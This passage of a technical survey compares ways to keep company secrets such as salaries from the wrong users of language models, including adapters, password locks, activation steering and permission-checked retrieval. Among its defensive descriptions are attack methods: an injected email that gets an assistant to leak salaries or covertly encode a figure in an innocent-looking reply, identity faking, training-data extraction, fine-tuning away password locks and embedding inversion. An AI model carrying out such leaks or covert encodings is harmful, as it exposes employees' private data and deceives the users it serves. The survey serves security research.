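This protection is weak, because the public part hardly matters when *N* is much larger than *m*. Jiang and colleagues used 500 public documents in their experiments. For an owner with 50,000 private documents, the private average would make up 99% of the published numbers, and an outsider who guessed *N* even roughly could recover most of the rest. Their guarantee also covers only the router, but the owner publishes the expert's weights too, and these contain far more information about the data.

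MetaMoE did better than FlexOlmo on ordinary tasks, scoring 81.6% against 77.5% on three tests of common-sense reasoning using Llama-3.1-8B. But its experts can't be removed as easily, because its last step fine-tunes them all together on the public documents. Deleting one expert would not undo its influence on the others.

FlexOlmo has a milder version of the same problem. An optional step adjusts all the router embeddings together, using public documents that each owner chose for their resemblance to its private data. If an owner later withdraws, its choice of documents still affects the remaining embeddings, though probably very little. The claim that removing an expert removes all influence of its data is therefore strictly true only if the developers skip this step or repeat it without that owner.

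### What removal guarantees

When the software leaves out the only part trained on the salary file, Bob cannot extract the file from the weights, however he words his questions. SecureLLM, AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo all offer this protection, which is stronger than any refusal or filter because the remaining weights were never trained on the figures. It requires correct permissions, and the model must not be able to influence which parts the software chooses. It also fails if the same figures appear in other training data that Bob may access. If a budget memo that he may read quotes three salaries, the part trained on budget memos can repeat them.

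This protection does not extend to the people who have access, or to the company if one of them is careless or an attacker takes over their assistant. Alabdulkareem and colleagues say that authorised users have full access. In AdapterSwap, Mistral with the correct adapter had a perplexity of 1.4 on its training pages, so it could predict much of the text almost word for word.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues tested how much training data they could extract from FlexOlmo's mathematics expert. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from that data and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

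| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included | 0.7% |
| Model trained on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |

To check that the extraction method worked, the FlexOlmo researchers also ran it on a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, and extracted 60% of the documents. They consider FlexOlmo's low extraction rates acceptable to some data owners, but advise anyone with sensitive data to train their expert with differential privacy. Differential privacy would bring back the problem of protecting secrets spread over many records.

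The rates may also underestimate the risk to a company's files. The mathematics expert was trained for three passes over its data, whereas Fleshman and colleagues trained each adapter for ten passes over a much smaller collection, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Ahmed and colleagues pushed the commercial models with a long series of prompts, but the researchers did not try this on their model.

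An outsider can exploit an authorised user's access by prompt injection. Suppose Alice's assistant runs with the personnel part attached, and an outsider sends an email instructing it to include typical salaries in its reply. The assistant could supply figures from its weights without opening the salary file. A system that labels data by what is in the context could let the reply through, because the salary file was never in the context.

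Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the all-documents rule to everyone involved in an exchange, including the recipients. When Alice writes to Bob, the assistant may use only a model that Bob could also use. Alabdulkareem and colleagues suggest the same for adapters, so that a message carries only knowledge from silos that both people can read. For mail to someone outside the company, Bhatt and colleagues use the general public model. With this rule, the assistant cannot leak to outsiders what the company's fine-tuned weights contain, but it cannot use the company's fine-tuning when Alice writes to customers or suppliers.

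## One shared model that answers according to permission

Separate adapters can keep the salary file out of Bob's reach, but a company has to store, update and serve one for every group. To avoid that work, it can train one set of weights on everything and make the model answer Alice and Bob differently. This breaks the all-documents rule, so the protection depends entirely on how the system changes the model's behaviour for Bob.

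### Writing the rules into the prompt

The simplest method is to tell an ordinary model who may see what. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested seven models this way in an invented company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained the record of the employee being asked about, five other records and two rules. Employees could see their own data, and the only others who could see it were the personnel department and the employee's supervisor.

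Each model answered three sets of 3,500 questions. The correct response was the exact fact if the request was permitted and a fixed refusal sentence if it was forbidden. In the last column, the person asking imitated the format of the system prompt to pass as someone else.

| Model | Permitted requests handled correctly | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Faked identity handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
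| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 57.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 94.6% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.3% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

Llama 3.3 did best on permitted requests largely because it answered almost everyone. Some failures were not leaks, as GPT-4o mini often gave wrong facts or ignored the required format. GPT-4o correctly handled only 59.3% of requests from supervisors, who are always entitled to an answer. Current models would probably do better than these older ones, but the test was easy, with tidy records and two short rules.

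Training helps models follow permission rules. In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small, compressed models to follow the benchmark's rules and improved their results by up to 21.7%, with little loss on general tasks. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared prompting, a separate permission check and fine-tuning on questions about databases. Wrongful answers and wrongful refusals both persisted.

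The 2026 fine-tuning study also proves a limit that applies to any defence. Let *p* be an attacker's chance of guessing a secret and *G* the number of values it could take. The attacker's advantage over blind guessing is

Adv = (*p* − 1/*G*) / (1 − 1/*G*).

Suppose Bob knows that a colleague's salary falls into one of ten bands, and the colleague's job title lets him pick the right band 40% of the time. His advantage is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.33, before he asks the model anything, so no access control can remove it.

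Answering or refusing may also be too crude a choice. In October 2026, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, trained models to vary the detail of an answer with the user's role. Asked about the last quarter, the model might give an analyst the revenue trend and an executive the profit targets and takeover plans as well. The training uses reinforcement learning, with a second language model judging how much of each answer falls within the user's permissions. One part of the reward is

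*R* = α*M*(authorised) − β*M*(unauthorised), with α > β > 0,

where each *M* is a share of the answer's content. An answer that is half unauthorised still earns a positive score on this part, so the training relies on a further penalty for each forbidden fact that the judge finds, including paraphrases.

On business and medical records, the trained models disclosed the appropriate amount in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for the other methods. Srivastav and colleagues assume that another part of the system has established the user's role and prevented anyone from changing it, so their results provide little evidence about the faked identities in the table.

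### A password that the model learns

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a credential, a key of ten random tokens, in the system prompt. Preference optimisation, the method behind SecAlign, teaches the model to answer protected questions in full when the key is present and to refuse when it is absent. Other questions get a normal answer either way. As in the instruction hierarchy, only training makes the model respect the system prompt.

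Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of protected knowledge on Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Llama 3 8B. The first was medicine, for which they used about 7,320 questions from an online forum. The second was facts about 20 of 200 invented authors, which they first trained into the models. With the key, Llama 3 scored 92.5 on the medical questions, about the same as a model fine-tuned on them without a lock (91.8). Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 65.2 to 63.9.

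The medical lock was at least 99.7% accurate on all three models. Accuracy on the invented authors ranged from 94.8% to 98.1%, but a model that answers everything would score 90.9% on that test, because few of the cases call for a refusal. The published precision and recall imply that Llama 2 7B answered about 69 of the 400 protected questions without the key, Llama 3 about 43 and Llama 2 13B about five.

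These leaks seem to conflict with another result. Liu and colleagues tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and report that the models refused every protected question. Perhaps the models are more likely to refuse when given a meaningless string than when given no string.

Bob has no realistic chance of guessing the key, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different keys. He would do better to look for a question that the model answers without the key, and Liu and colleagues tested no such attacks. The key also appears in the context of every authorised session, so an injected email might get Alice's assistant to repeat it. There is only one key, so there are only two levels of access, and replacing the key would mean training the model again.

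Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who holds the weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) consider vulnerability to such an attacker the central weakness of passwords in the prompt. They cite 2024 experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and others on similar password-locked models, in which fine-tuning on a few demonstrations recovered the locked abilities without the password.

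### Steering the model's internal state

A second approach leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces visibly different activations depending on the permission the model is told to apply. Their method, AAAC, uses this difference as follows:

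1. Before deployment, the developers run sample questions under each department's permission and average the activations at a few middle layers. This average is the department's anchor.
2. When Bob asks a question, software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for his department.
3. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the software returns a refusal.
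4. In between, the software moves the activations towards Bob's anchor and slightly away from the anchors of departments he has no access to.

If *h* is the current activation, *c*ₚ is Bob's anchor and each *c*ⱼ is a forbidden one, the software adds

α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σ (*c*ⱼ − *h*).

The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, because stronger steering made the answers less fluent.

They built a set of 11,000 questions covering five departments and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Attackers impersonated other roles and disguised their instructions. These attacks succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt contained no access rules and 28% to 31% of the time when it did. With AAAC, they succeeded 8.4% to 10.1% of the time, and responses took 10% to 25% longer. On ordinary questions, the violation rate fell from a range of 2.5% to 4.7% to under 1%. That measure counts restricted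 terms, so it could miss a secret expressed in other words. The tests used single questions, so they did not cover what Bob could piece together over a long conversation.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, a later paper from largely the same group, learn the correction instead of using averages. They found that permissions shift activations along only a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit learns a small set of such directions, *R*, and computes *z* = *Rh*, the activation's position along them. It changes *z* to a new value *z*′ using a few learned numbers specific to the user's permission, then passes on

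*h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*).

The researchers tested it on about 16,000 hospital documents, using four roles with four permission levels each. The model's context contained the relevant record, including fields the user was not allowed to see. In the table, a leak is an answer that reveals a restricted field, and F1 measures how well the answers reproduced the permitted facts.

| Method | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Leaks, Qwen2.5-7B | F1, Qwen2.5-7B |
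|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet (earlier steering method) | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| Permit, better version | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When attackers told the Llama model to pretend they were administrators, Permit leaked 1.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% when the rules were in the prompt. Sun and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee and warn that stronger adaptive attackers may get through.

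Neither team tested against an attacker who has the weights, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude tampering with the model. This matters little for a hospital record in the context, because the weights do not contain it. But if the company had trained the salaries into the model, anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the steering step.

### Using less of the model

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply least privilege to the computation itself. A model's layers multiply activations by large tables of weights. In their Nested Least-Privilege Networks, each chosen table *W* becomes a product of two thinner tables, *B* and *A*. For a request with privilege level *g*, the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

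*W*(*g*) = Σ *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to *g*,

where *B*ᵢ is a column and *A*ᵢ a row. A lower *g* leaves the model with fewer computations it can perform. Ordinary software chooses the level for each request, for example from the user's role, and can restore full ability for the next one. The developers fine-tune the model at full privilege and at randomly chosen lower levels, since simply cutting a finished model's tables down makes it fail badly.

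On Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, accuracy at checking whether brackets match fell steadily with *g*, and it fell first on the hard cases. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Rauba and colleagues reduced individual blocks of the network instead of the whole model, and found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects.

School subjects are very different from access lists, though. A single level works only if each user's permissions include everything below them, but Alice may be allowed to see personnel files while a colleague in finance is allowed to see accounts that she can't. Settings for individual blocks could solve this, but no experiment tried to hide one department's documents. Rauba and colleagues did not test an attacker who has the weights, and they acknowledge that adaptive prompts or fine-tuning might recover what they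 suppressed. An attacker with the weights could restore the full model without fine-tuning by setting *g* to its maximum.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models for the case where everyone has the weights. Their key is a list of swaps that exchange individual neurons and attention heads between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The model runs as released unless the key is applied, which rearranges the same weights into a model with more knowledge.

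Shuffling an ordinary model in this way breaks it. When the researchers swapped 5% of the weights of Qwen3-8B at random, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore have to train for both arrangements from the beginning:

1. They pretrain on public English text, running the model in both arrangements. Only the rearranged run adjusts the 5% that the key moves, while both runs adjust the rest. The public arrangement thus learns to rely on the other 95%.
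2. They then freeze the 95% and train the remaining 5% on private data in the rearranged form. A penalty discourages any change in the public model's predictions.

The two models had 180 million and 650 million weights. After further training on 4 billion tokens of Spanish, the larger model got steadily better at Spanish with the key and did not improve without it. After instruction training, its win rate on a standard test of following instructions rose above 85% with the key and dropped to about 15% without it. The smaller model learned 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

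A version with three keys, trained in turn on German, Turkish and Spanish, kept its ability in each earlier language while learning the next. Running the rearranged model on every twentieth step added only about 5% to pretraining computation, and a tiered model needed only about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.

The key is also small. For the 180M model it would take up 5.85 KiB, making it about 560 times smaller than an adapter that learned Spanish equally well. For the 650M model it would be about 859 times smaller. The figure of more than 7,000 times is calculated for models with at least 100 billion weights, which the researchers did not train. All these sizes assume an ideal encoding that they have not yet built.

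Theirs is the only one of these designs tested against attackers who hold the weights. All three attacks targeted the 180M model, the first two using the biographies:

- An attacker who had half of the biographies fine-tuned the public model on them. After 100 passes it still recalled nothing from the other half, just like a model that had never seen any of them.
- An attacker had part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply.
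- An attacker looked for the moved weights by their size, because private training tends to make them smaller. Even knowing how many to look for, the attacker identified them only roughly, with an F1 score of 0.54 at best, and still did not know which to swap with which.

The second result shows that leaking half the key would not expose half the secrets. It does not rule out a clever search for the whole key. El Feghali and colleagues say they did not try structured searches or analyze activations, and they offer no cryptographic proof. If the key leaked, the company would find it hard to recover, because it could not withdraw copies of the weights already in circulation. A company also cannot add such a lock to a commercial model it rents, because the method has to start with pretraining.

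### Shared weights or separate ones

All of these designs leave the salaries somewhere in the weights that Bob's requests use, and rely on a learned tendency, a threshold or a secret arrangement to keep them from him. With separate adapters, Bob's requests go to weights that were never trained on the salaries. Zhang and colleagues reply that knowledge tied to one permission is so entangled with general ability that nobody can separate it without damaging the model.

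They assume this without testing it. The assumption is plausible for a finished model trained on everything at once, but much less convincing when developers plan the separation before training. FlexOlmo, for example, lost little performance by training its experts separately. Separation hurts performance when an answer needs several departments' knowledge at once, as in SecureLLM's questions across silos, and a shared model has an advantage there.

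The argument from entanglement also matters less for a salary than for a writing style. A model does not need to know what one person earns to reason or write well, so it loses little general ability if the company trains that fact into a separate part. Diffuse knowledge, such as how the company usually negotiates with suppliers, is harder to isolate and often less damaging if it leaks.

If the company keeps the model on its own servers, Bob can only ask it questions, so the lack of tests against stolen weights matters less. But the steering methods still let through 1% to 10% of attacks, which mostly relied on impersonation. Nobody has yet attacked these methods with the kind of automated search that Nasr and colleagues used against defences trained into a model.

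## Keeping sensitive facts in a store outside the weights

Users cannot extract a salary from a model's weights if the model was never trained on it. A company can therefore leave language skill and general knowledge in a model that everyone shares, and keep salaries in a database that the model consults when a request calls for them. An administrator can list, correct or delete entries in the database and decide who may read each one. If an employee gets a raise, the administrator changes one row, and the next answer uses the new figure.

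Some researchers have trained models specifically to use facts from an outside store, while most companies use an ordinary model with retrieval. In both cases, software outside the model can check permissions before giving the model any facts. But the model may then repeat those facts to the wrong person.

### Models trained to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, use Napoleon's birth as an example. A model needs to know that people are born on some date in some place, because this helps it write about anyone. The exact date, August 15, 1769, helps with almost nothing else. Their Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs), which the 2025 paper called Large Memory Language Models, learn the general part and look up the rest:

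1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents. Each fact becomes an entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769.
2. The researchers filter out badly formed or unsupported entries and fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. That model then marks the facts in the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produces a database of 54.6 million entries and a copy of the text with a lookup at each marked fact.
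3. They train a new model on the marked text. Training normally rewards a model for predicting every token, but here it skips the values that the lookups return. If *M* is the set of positions those values occupy, the loss is −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over every position *t* outside *M*. The model learns to write a lookup and use the result, but gains nothing by memorising the value.
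4. In use, the model writes a lookup such as "Napoleon, birth date". Software finds the closest entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

The models had between 124 million and 382 million weights. The largest scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0, and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 34.0.

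Deleting a fact from the store takes one database operation. In a test using facts about invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test did not detect a difference between the result and a model that had never seen those facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. A leading method that retrains the weights to forget the same facts reduced the model's general ability.

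The weights still hold some facts, however. With the database switched off, the largest model's FactScore fell to 12.8, slightly below the ordinary model's. On T-REx, which asks a model to complete a factual sentence, it scored 38.5 without the database, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's 52.0. Some of its correct answers were probably good guesses, because T-REx asks about things like a person's profession, but the researchers acknowledge that the method leaves some knowledge in the weights.

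### What Co-LMLM changes

The first design can store only facts that fit a rigid format. A salary fits, but "the Leeds office will close unless sales recover by March" does not. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Co-LMLM, which stores any phrase from the training text with a link to the document it came from.

It also changes how the model asks. Instead of writing a lookup in words, the model produces a special marker. Software takes the list of numbers that the model's last layer has computed at that point and fetches the phrase whose stored numbers match it best. To teach the model to produce useful numbers, the researchers pair every marked phrase with a question that it answers. If *f* is the list of numbers at the marker and *q* is the list for its question, training reduces

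−log [ exp(*f*·*q*/τ) / Σₖ exp(*f*·*q*ₖ/τ) ],

where the sum covers all the questions in the current batch and τ is a constant. This pulls *f* towards its own question and away from the others. The full loss also includes the same term with the roles of *f* and *q* swapped. As before, training skips the stored phrases themselves.

The table shows results for models with 360 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The store had about 240 million entries.

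| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx (completing factual sentences) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

A version of Co-LMLM trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Co-LMLM could search its store, while the other two models had to answer from memory.

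For privacy, the most important comparison is between the last column and the ordinary model. The low SimpleQA and PopQA scores are weak evidence of whether skipping the phrases works, because an ordinary model this small also answers few of the questions correctly. T-REx gives better evidence. Without its store, Co-LMLM completed about 60% as many sentences as the ordinary model, so it memorised less but still memorised a good deal. The version trained on web text scored 9.2 on TriviaQA without its store, about half the ordinary model's 18.6. On FactScore, however, Co-LMLM beat the ordinary model even without its store.

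These tests ask ordinary questions and don't try to extract the facts. Feldman and colleagues switched off the store by stopping the model from producing its marker, which may have confused the model as well as cutting it off from the facts. The weights could therefore hold more than the scores indicate. An extraction test like those used on the commercial models for memorised books would better show whether Bob could recover a skipped salary.

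The protection also covers only the facts that software marks. If the software overlooks a salary in a meeting note, the model trains on it like any other text. The tests used one store that answered every query, so an office would have to add permissions. Co-LMLM's links to source documents would help, since software could hide an entry from anyone who isn't allowed to read its source.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) adapts an already trained model to an existing database. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights were fine-tuned on paragraphs that GPT-5 mini wrote from the database's entries. Training again skipped the returned values, but the models kept whatever they had learned before. In 10% of the training lookups, the model received a failure marker instead of a value, which taught it to answer from its weights when a lookup fails. This is reasonable for trivia,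 but if the software refused Bob's salary lookup with the same marker, the model might make up a plausible figure. A version for office use would have to learn to tell Bob that it cannot answer.

### Retrieval that checks permissions

An ordinary model can use a store without special training. Typically, software converts each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. It then adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the model's context. This matching doesn't depend on who is asking, so anyone's question about salaries would probably retrieve a salary table.

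Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, from the software company Red Hat, measured the result with 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments. They sent 300 queries that asked for another department's files. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage. A secure search should return a document *d* to a user *u* with question *q* only if

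relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the threshold for a good match and *P* is the access policy. With this check in place, no query returned a forbidden passage. Nor did any of 90 prompt injections, because the policy takes no account of how the question is worded. The check took about 19 milliseconds.

Software can check permissions before the search ranks anything, so that it considers only documents Bob may read, or afterwards, by discarding results he may not see. Both keep forbidden documents out of the model's context, but filtering afterwards can leave Bob with almost nothing, because in a large store other people's documents can fill the search's shortlist of best matches. When Arceo and Narsing tested filtering afterwards, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2%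 with 50,000, even though the search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. Databases that can apply the filter during the search avoid this loss.

Filtering afterwards can also leak data. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed that hidden records can affect how long a search takes and how a text-search system scores the results a user is allowed to see. By sending many queries and comparing the responses, a legitimate user could reconstruct entire hidden records or the approximate text of hidden documents. The attacks worked on widely used systems, including the PostgreSQL database. Espiritu and Cash call filtering afterwards "fundamentally flawed" for databases that allow rich queries. Bob would have a harder time doing this if he could search only through an assistant that sends a few simple kinds of query.

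In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) put 50,000 documents in a PostgreSQL database that enforces permissions itself. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), the share of queries that leaked another customer's data fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This figure covers only the documents that the search returned, so it doesn't include what a patient user could infer from the search's timing.

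Enforcing permissions in the database still has a clear advantage over writing the filter into each of the assistant's tools. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that *n* tools that read *m* tables give programmers up to *n* × *m* places to forget the filter. With ten tools and 20 tables, that is up to 200 places. A tool with a missing filter returns other people's data without an error message.

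### Asking the model to withhold

A company could instead give the model everything and tell it what to keep from whom. Fazlija and colleagues found that models often broke such rules for employee records, and stronger models have done the same in newer tests. In *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026), an assistant answers workplace messages on behalf of one member of a team of 20. Its notes include something private about that person, such as a health condition. A colleague then asks a work question to which a careless answer would reveal the private fact, and the prompt states who must not find out.

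GPT-5.5 revealed the private information in 14% of cases when replying to one colleague and in 27% when replying to the whole group. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10% and 23%. Five small open models, of the kind a company might run itself to protect its data, leaked it in 41% to 64% of replies to one colleague and 57% to 70% of replies to the group. The newest models may leak less, but a filter that kept the private note out of the context would have prevented all of these leaks.

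A model-based filter is not obviously better than a simple rule. The survey describes ARBITER, which uses AI to judge what each role may see. Its F1 score was 0.89 over 389 queries, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a fixed filter.

Security specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, also recommend limiting each search to the user's permissions and filtering the results before they reach the context. They write that "the model is never the control", in guidance summarised by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built a permission check that runs before the system fetches any text. It compares a document's label with the requester's role and responsibilities, and never reads the request or the document. Its decisions matched the written policy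 on all 2,520 combinations of person and document in an invented clinic.

### When the answer goes to someone else

Checking the asker's permissions stops Bob from retrieving Alice's files, but it doesn't prevent a leak when Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply to him. Alice has permission to read the salary file, so the search can return it and the assistant could include its contents in the reply.

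Having Alice approve each draft would catch an obvious mistake, but she would probably miss the kind of leak that Bhatt and colleagues describe. In their worked example, an attacker sends Alice an ordinary-looking email with a hidden instruction. When she asks the assistant to draft a reply, it retrieves a confidential business figure from her mailbox. The draft never states the figure, but it includes an innocuous detail that the attacker knows how to interpret. Alice reads a sensible message and sends it. Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how often this attack succeeds, but their example shows why reviewing the wording is not enough.

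Their solution is to check the permissions of everyone involved before the model sees any retrieved text. Let *R* be the set containing the asker and all the recipients. A document may enter the context only if

*R* ⊆ readers(*d*),

meaning that every one of them may read it. This is the retrieval counterpart of the all-documents rule for fine-tuning. When Alice replies to Bob, the assistant may use a budget memo that both can read, but not the salary file. If she copies in Charlie, who may not read the memo, the assistant has to leave that out too. For a shared document, *R* includes everyone who can open it, because an assistant that helps Alice revise a paragraph could otherwise add something from her private files.

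The assistant may still obey the hidden instruction and search for the figure, but the software will not return a document that the attacker is not allowed to read.

Labels can enforce a similar condition just before the message is sent, as FIDES does. Bhatt and colleagues object that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by disguising the data. The objection seems too strong if the policies check who may read the sources, because a reply that drew on the confidential figure would keep that figure's list of permitted readers, whatever its wording. The objection holds for policies that check only whether the recipient's address is trustworthy.

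The every-recipient rule makes the assistant much less useful. Most of Alice's mail is readable only by her and the sender, so a reply to Bob could draw on very little of it. Even telling Bob when she is free on Thursday requires her calendar, which he may not be able to open. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if Alice gives explicit consent, but an assistant that sends mail without her review has to leave out any document Bob can't open.

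Consent would work better if the software asked users to approve the use of a document rather than the text of a draft. In the demonstration, Alice could see the reply but couldn't tell that the assistant had opened a file about revenue. A request to use that file in a message to an outsider would have alerted her. But asking about every calendar entry would bring back confirmation fatigue.

### Private facts in permitted documents

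The permission check does not restrict documents that the user is allowed to use, so, as *Protection Is Not One Event* notes, a system that never retrieves anything without authorisation can still disclose too much. For example, Alice might ask for a project summary to show a client, forgetting that one of the files mentions a colleague's illness. A recipient check cannot help if the assistant does not know who will read the summary.

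Agents often include sensitive details in what they pass on. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, tests whether they can pass on the essential information in what they retrieve and leave out the sensitive parts. Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably help, and larger models sometimes leaked more. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer, and 12 leaked in more than half of their scenarios. Among the agents that completed over 75% of their tasks, the leak rate, excluding refusals, ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company would therefore learn little about how often an agent leaks from how many tasks it completes.

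Access lists usually apply to whole files, which is a problem when a file mixes public and private facts. If the minutes of a team meeting include one person's salary, the company must either hide the minutes from the team or show everyone the salary. The gate built by Thornton and colleagues has this limitation because it treats a record with both a diagnosis and a billing code as a single item. Labeling each part separately would be more precise but take more work.

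*SD-RAG* (2026) removes the private parts of retrieved text before the model that writes the answer sees it, so a prompt injection can't make that model reveal them. The hard part is then the redaction step, which has to recognise every private detail in free text, including those a reader could infer from what remains. A store of separate facts, like Co-LMLM's, would allow permissions for each fact, but someone would still have to assign them.

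### Embeddings and logs

Attackers who obtain text embeddings can often turn them back into text, although some companies store embeddings instead of text on the assumption that nobody can read a list of numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained models on pairs of texts and embeddings to reverse two commercial embedding services. On short instructions about health topics, they recovered 47.4% of the texts from OpenAI's embeddings and 31.6% from Mistral's, word for word apart from capitals and spacing. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%.

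The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and questions beginning "What are the symptoms of" may have been easy to reconstruct because they are repetitive. The researchers warn against applying the figures to medical records. Companies usually store their files in longer passages, which are probably harder to recover exactly. But an attacker could still learn, for example, that an office is closing from a reconstruction with some words wrong.

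Embeddings are hard to protect with encryption because the search needs them unencrypted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that whoever can read the store can read the documents, and notes that early versions of several of these databases had no login. Adding random noise to the embeddings is a common defence, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise and can then recover text. The embeddings of the salary file therefore need the same protection as the file.

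Logs create further copies of sensitive data. The guidance in Help Net Security recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. A prompt contains whatever the software retrieved, so the log of Alice's budget session would include the salaries. Deleting the salary file would not remove them from the log, and storage that nobody can alter makes it hard to honour a legal request to delete personal data. Ruzzetti and colleagues cite a study that found privacy violations in the intermediate records of agents' tool use even when the final answers looked safe. Anyone who can search the logs, such as a technician fixing a fault, may see data that the store would not have shown them.

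### Access lists that are wrong

Even a perfect gate only enforces its access lists, and people tend to grant too much access. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants decided which data an agent should receive for its tasks. Nearly all (97.0%) granted unnecessary access at least once, and 90% did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They granted too little access much less often, but they were mostly careful with sensitive data.

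A company with millions of badly labelled files might ask a model to write the access lists. Thornton and colleagues tested this with 105 documents from their invented clinic, using six models in seven configurations. The models matched the human sensitivity label for 78% to 86% of documents. They did worse at deciding which roles should have access, matching the human list for 23% to 80% of documents, depending on the configuration. When the gate used the models' labels, it released between 9 and 64 combinations of person and document that the human policy would have refused, and refused between 26 and 100 that the policy would have allowed.

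One person wrote the human labels, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements. But each model was also inconsistent, changing between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions when it labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions. Taking a majority vote did not reliably help. In a separate test, the models judged 214 cases based on court decisions about HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model matched the courts' decisions in 87.8% of the cases but would have allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

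Thornton and colleagues argue that a larger model would not solve this, because a document's text shows what it is about but not who should see it. A nurse's right to read a chart depends on which patients the nurse looks after, and the chart may not include that information. The researchers suggest that a model could draft the descriptive labels while an accountable person decides on access, but they have not tested this.

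Permission lists also have to be kept up to date. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) speeds up permission-filtered search by grouping documents that the same people may read and copying some of them into several groups. It leaves efficient handling of withdrawn permissions to future work. If Alice moves from personnel to another department, every copy and index that still gives her access to personnel documents has to be updated before her next search.

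## What is deployed and why no design has become standard

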